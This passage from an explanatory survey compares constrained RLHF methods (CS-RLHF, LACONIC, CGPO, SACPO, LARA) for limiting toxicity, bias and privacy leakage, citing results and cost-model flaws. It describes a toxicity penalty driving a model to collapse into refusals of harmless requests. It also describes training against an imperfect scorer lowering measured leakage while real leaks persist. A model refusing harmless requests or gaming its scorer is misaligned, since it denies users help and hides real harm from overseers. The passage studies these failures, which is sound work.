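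CS-RLHF also limits average harm across replies, so safe replies can offset some harmful ones. The researchers reject a limit on each reply because they expect training against the worst case to be brittle. Human judges rated CS-RLHF's replies more harmless than Safe RLHF's on 677 of 1,172 prompts and less harmless on 455. But CS-RLHF uses both a new cost model and a new penalty, and the researchers leave separating their effects to future work.

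### Penalties that continue below the limit

In the standard method, a positive multiplier keeps rewarding every reduction in a cost, even in replies that are already well within the limit. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, studied the consequences when the cost is the length of a reply. They trained small models to solve mathematics problems within an average token budget and compared two costs:

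- linear: (length − budget) / budget
- clipped: max((length − budget) / budget, 0)

With the linear cost and a budget of 550 tokens, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell from 40% to 8% during training, as its replies shrank to fewer than 10 tokens. The clipped cost, which treats all replies within the budget alike, avoided this collapse. But by the end of training, the linear version had recovered to 37.18% on four sets of test problems, against 37.24% for the clipped version. With a larger budget and another model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, the linear version ended about a point less accurate than the clipped version and wrote replies 55% longer.

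A toxicity penalty could cause a similar collapse into refusals. If a classifier gives ordinary helpful text a score of 0.02 and a refusal 0.001, a high multiplier rewards refusing even when nothing in the helpful text is offensive. Clipping the score, so that anything below 0.02 counts as 0.02, would remove that incentive. Clipping suits a length limit, since a 500-token answer is as acceptable as a 550-token one if both are within the budget. It suits privacy less well, because a reply that discloses a twentieth of somebody's details is worse than one that discloses none.

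Copying LACONIC's cap on the multiplier would be more dangerous. Liu, Zhao and colleagues set the cap low enough that a correct answer always scores above a wrong one, however long the correct answer is. Under the same rule for privacy, a helpful reply would always score above an unhelpful one, however much private information it leaked.

The study supports learned multipliers. With a learned multiplier and a budget of 1,000 tokens, DeepScaleR-1.5B reached 47.1% accuracy, and its test replies averaged 1,643 tokens. The fixed weight that produced replies closest to that length gave 41.5% accuracy and averaged 1,528 tokens, though the researchers tried only three fixed weights above zero. Changing the multiplier's step size tenfold hardly affected the results, so the instability that worries Li, Ju and Shroff isn't inevitable.

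Those test replies were also far over the budget of 1,000 tokens. The average had stayed near the budget in training, where the software cut replies off at 4,000 tokens. The test problems were different, and replies could run to 32,000 tokens. A limit on leakage could fail in the same way when users ask harder or stranger questions than those in training.

### Checking each reply, training in stages and filtering

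In Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), which researchers at Meta introduced in 2024, each judge checks whether every reply satisfies a constraint during training. Some judges are programs that apply a fixed rule, and others are language models. In one version, a reply that fails any check earns no reward, so safe replies can't offset it. A designer could add separate judges for insults, stereotypes and private details. But a yes-or-no verdict treats a leaked surname the same as a leaked medical history, and a judge that reads one reply at a time would miss the unequal job recommendations described earlier.

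Another approach trains for one goal after another. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, call theirs SACPO. It relies on the exp(reward / β) rule for the best policy under a KL penalty. If the reward is help + λ · safety, the exponential splits into two factors:

exp((help + λ · safety) / β) = exp(help / β) · exp(safety / (β/λ))

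Training first for helpfulness with a KL coefficient of β, and then for safety with a coefficient of β/λ, should therefore give the same policy as training for both at once, provided the second stage measures its KL penalty from the model the first stage produced. The order makes no difference in theory, and further harms can be added as further stages, so a team could train for toxicity, bias and privacy in turn with a different dataset for each.

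The equation holds only if each stage finds its best policy exactly. In a real network, later training can undo some of what earlier training achieved. SACPO also needs the right λ, because it doesn't adjust λ during training to meet a limit. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, SACPO made the Llama model more helpful than any other method did, but its average cost was 4.12, above the limit of 0, and only 54% of its replies were safe. Peng and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so their version of SACPO may not have been the best possible.

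A designer can also apply limits when the model is run, as the LARA method does in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. Pandit and colleagues tested a simple form in which the model writes ten replies to a prompt and the software picks the one with the highest value of help − λ · max(cost − limit, 0). The limit applies to each reply, not to an average. More than 90% of the chosen replies were safe, compared with about 60% for Safe RLHF. The method takes ten times as much computation to write a reply. If all ten replies contain a leak, the chosen one does too, unless the software can fall back on a refusal.

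### The limit applies to the score

Each of these methods limits only the harm that a scorer detects. Suppose a model leaks private data in 4% of its replies and the scorer catches half of the leaks, so measured leakage is 2%. Training cuts measured leakage to 0.5% but has no effect on the leaks that the scorer misses. The real rate is then 2.5%, five times the measured rate. Before training it was only twice the measured rate, so training against the scorer has made it a less accurate measure, which is an example of Goodhart's law. HC-RLHF's guarantee would not prevent this, because a larger sample only makes the estimate of measured leakage more precise.

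The cost models in these studies are far from perfect. When Pandit and colleagues had Safe RLHF's model answer 1,000 prompts, Safe RLHF's cost model classified 94 of the replies as safe, while human experts confirmed that at least 714 were. According to the researchers, the cost model reacts to words such as "dangerous" and "unethical", even in a reply that warns somebody against a crime. Yet in Peng and colleagues' tests, a Safe RLHF cost model rated about 91% of a Safe RLHF model's replies safe. Different prompts probably explain much of the gap, but it is so large that neither figure means much on its own.

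The zero point of a learned scale can also be wrong. A cost model that learns from comparisons has to give the slightly worse of two harmless replies a higher cost, and enough such comparisons can push a harmless reply's cost above 0. Pandit and colleagues calculate that five replies could be enough, although their example assumes that every comparison raises the cost of the same reply. Safe RLHF uses safe and unsafe labels to fix the zero point, but HC-RLHF trains its cost model on comparisons alone. HC-RLHF guarantees that average cost is below 0, but without those labels 0 has no fixed meaning. RAD's comparison with the starting model doesn't depend on where the zero lies.

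None of these experiments set separate limits on bias, toxicity and privacy leakage. Those on harmful text used a single cost for all harms, and LACONIC limited only length. The HC-RLHF test comes closest to separate results, with a breakdown by subject that includes insults, social bias and privacy. GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF's replies to Safe RLHF's at least as often as the reverse in every category. But the published percentages imply only 83 prompts across eight categories, about ten in each, and a preference between two replies doesn't show whether either model kept its leaks below a limit.
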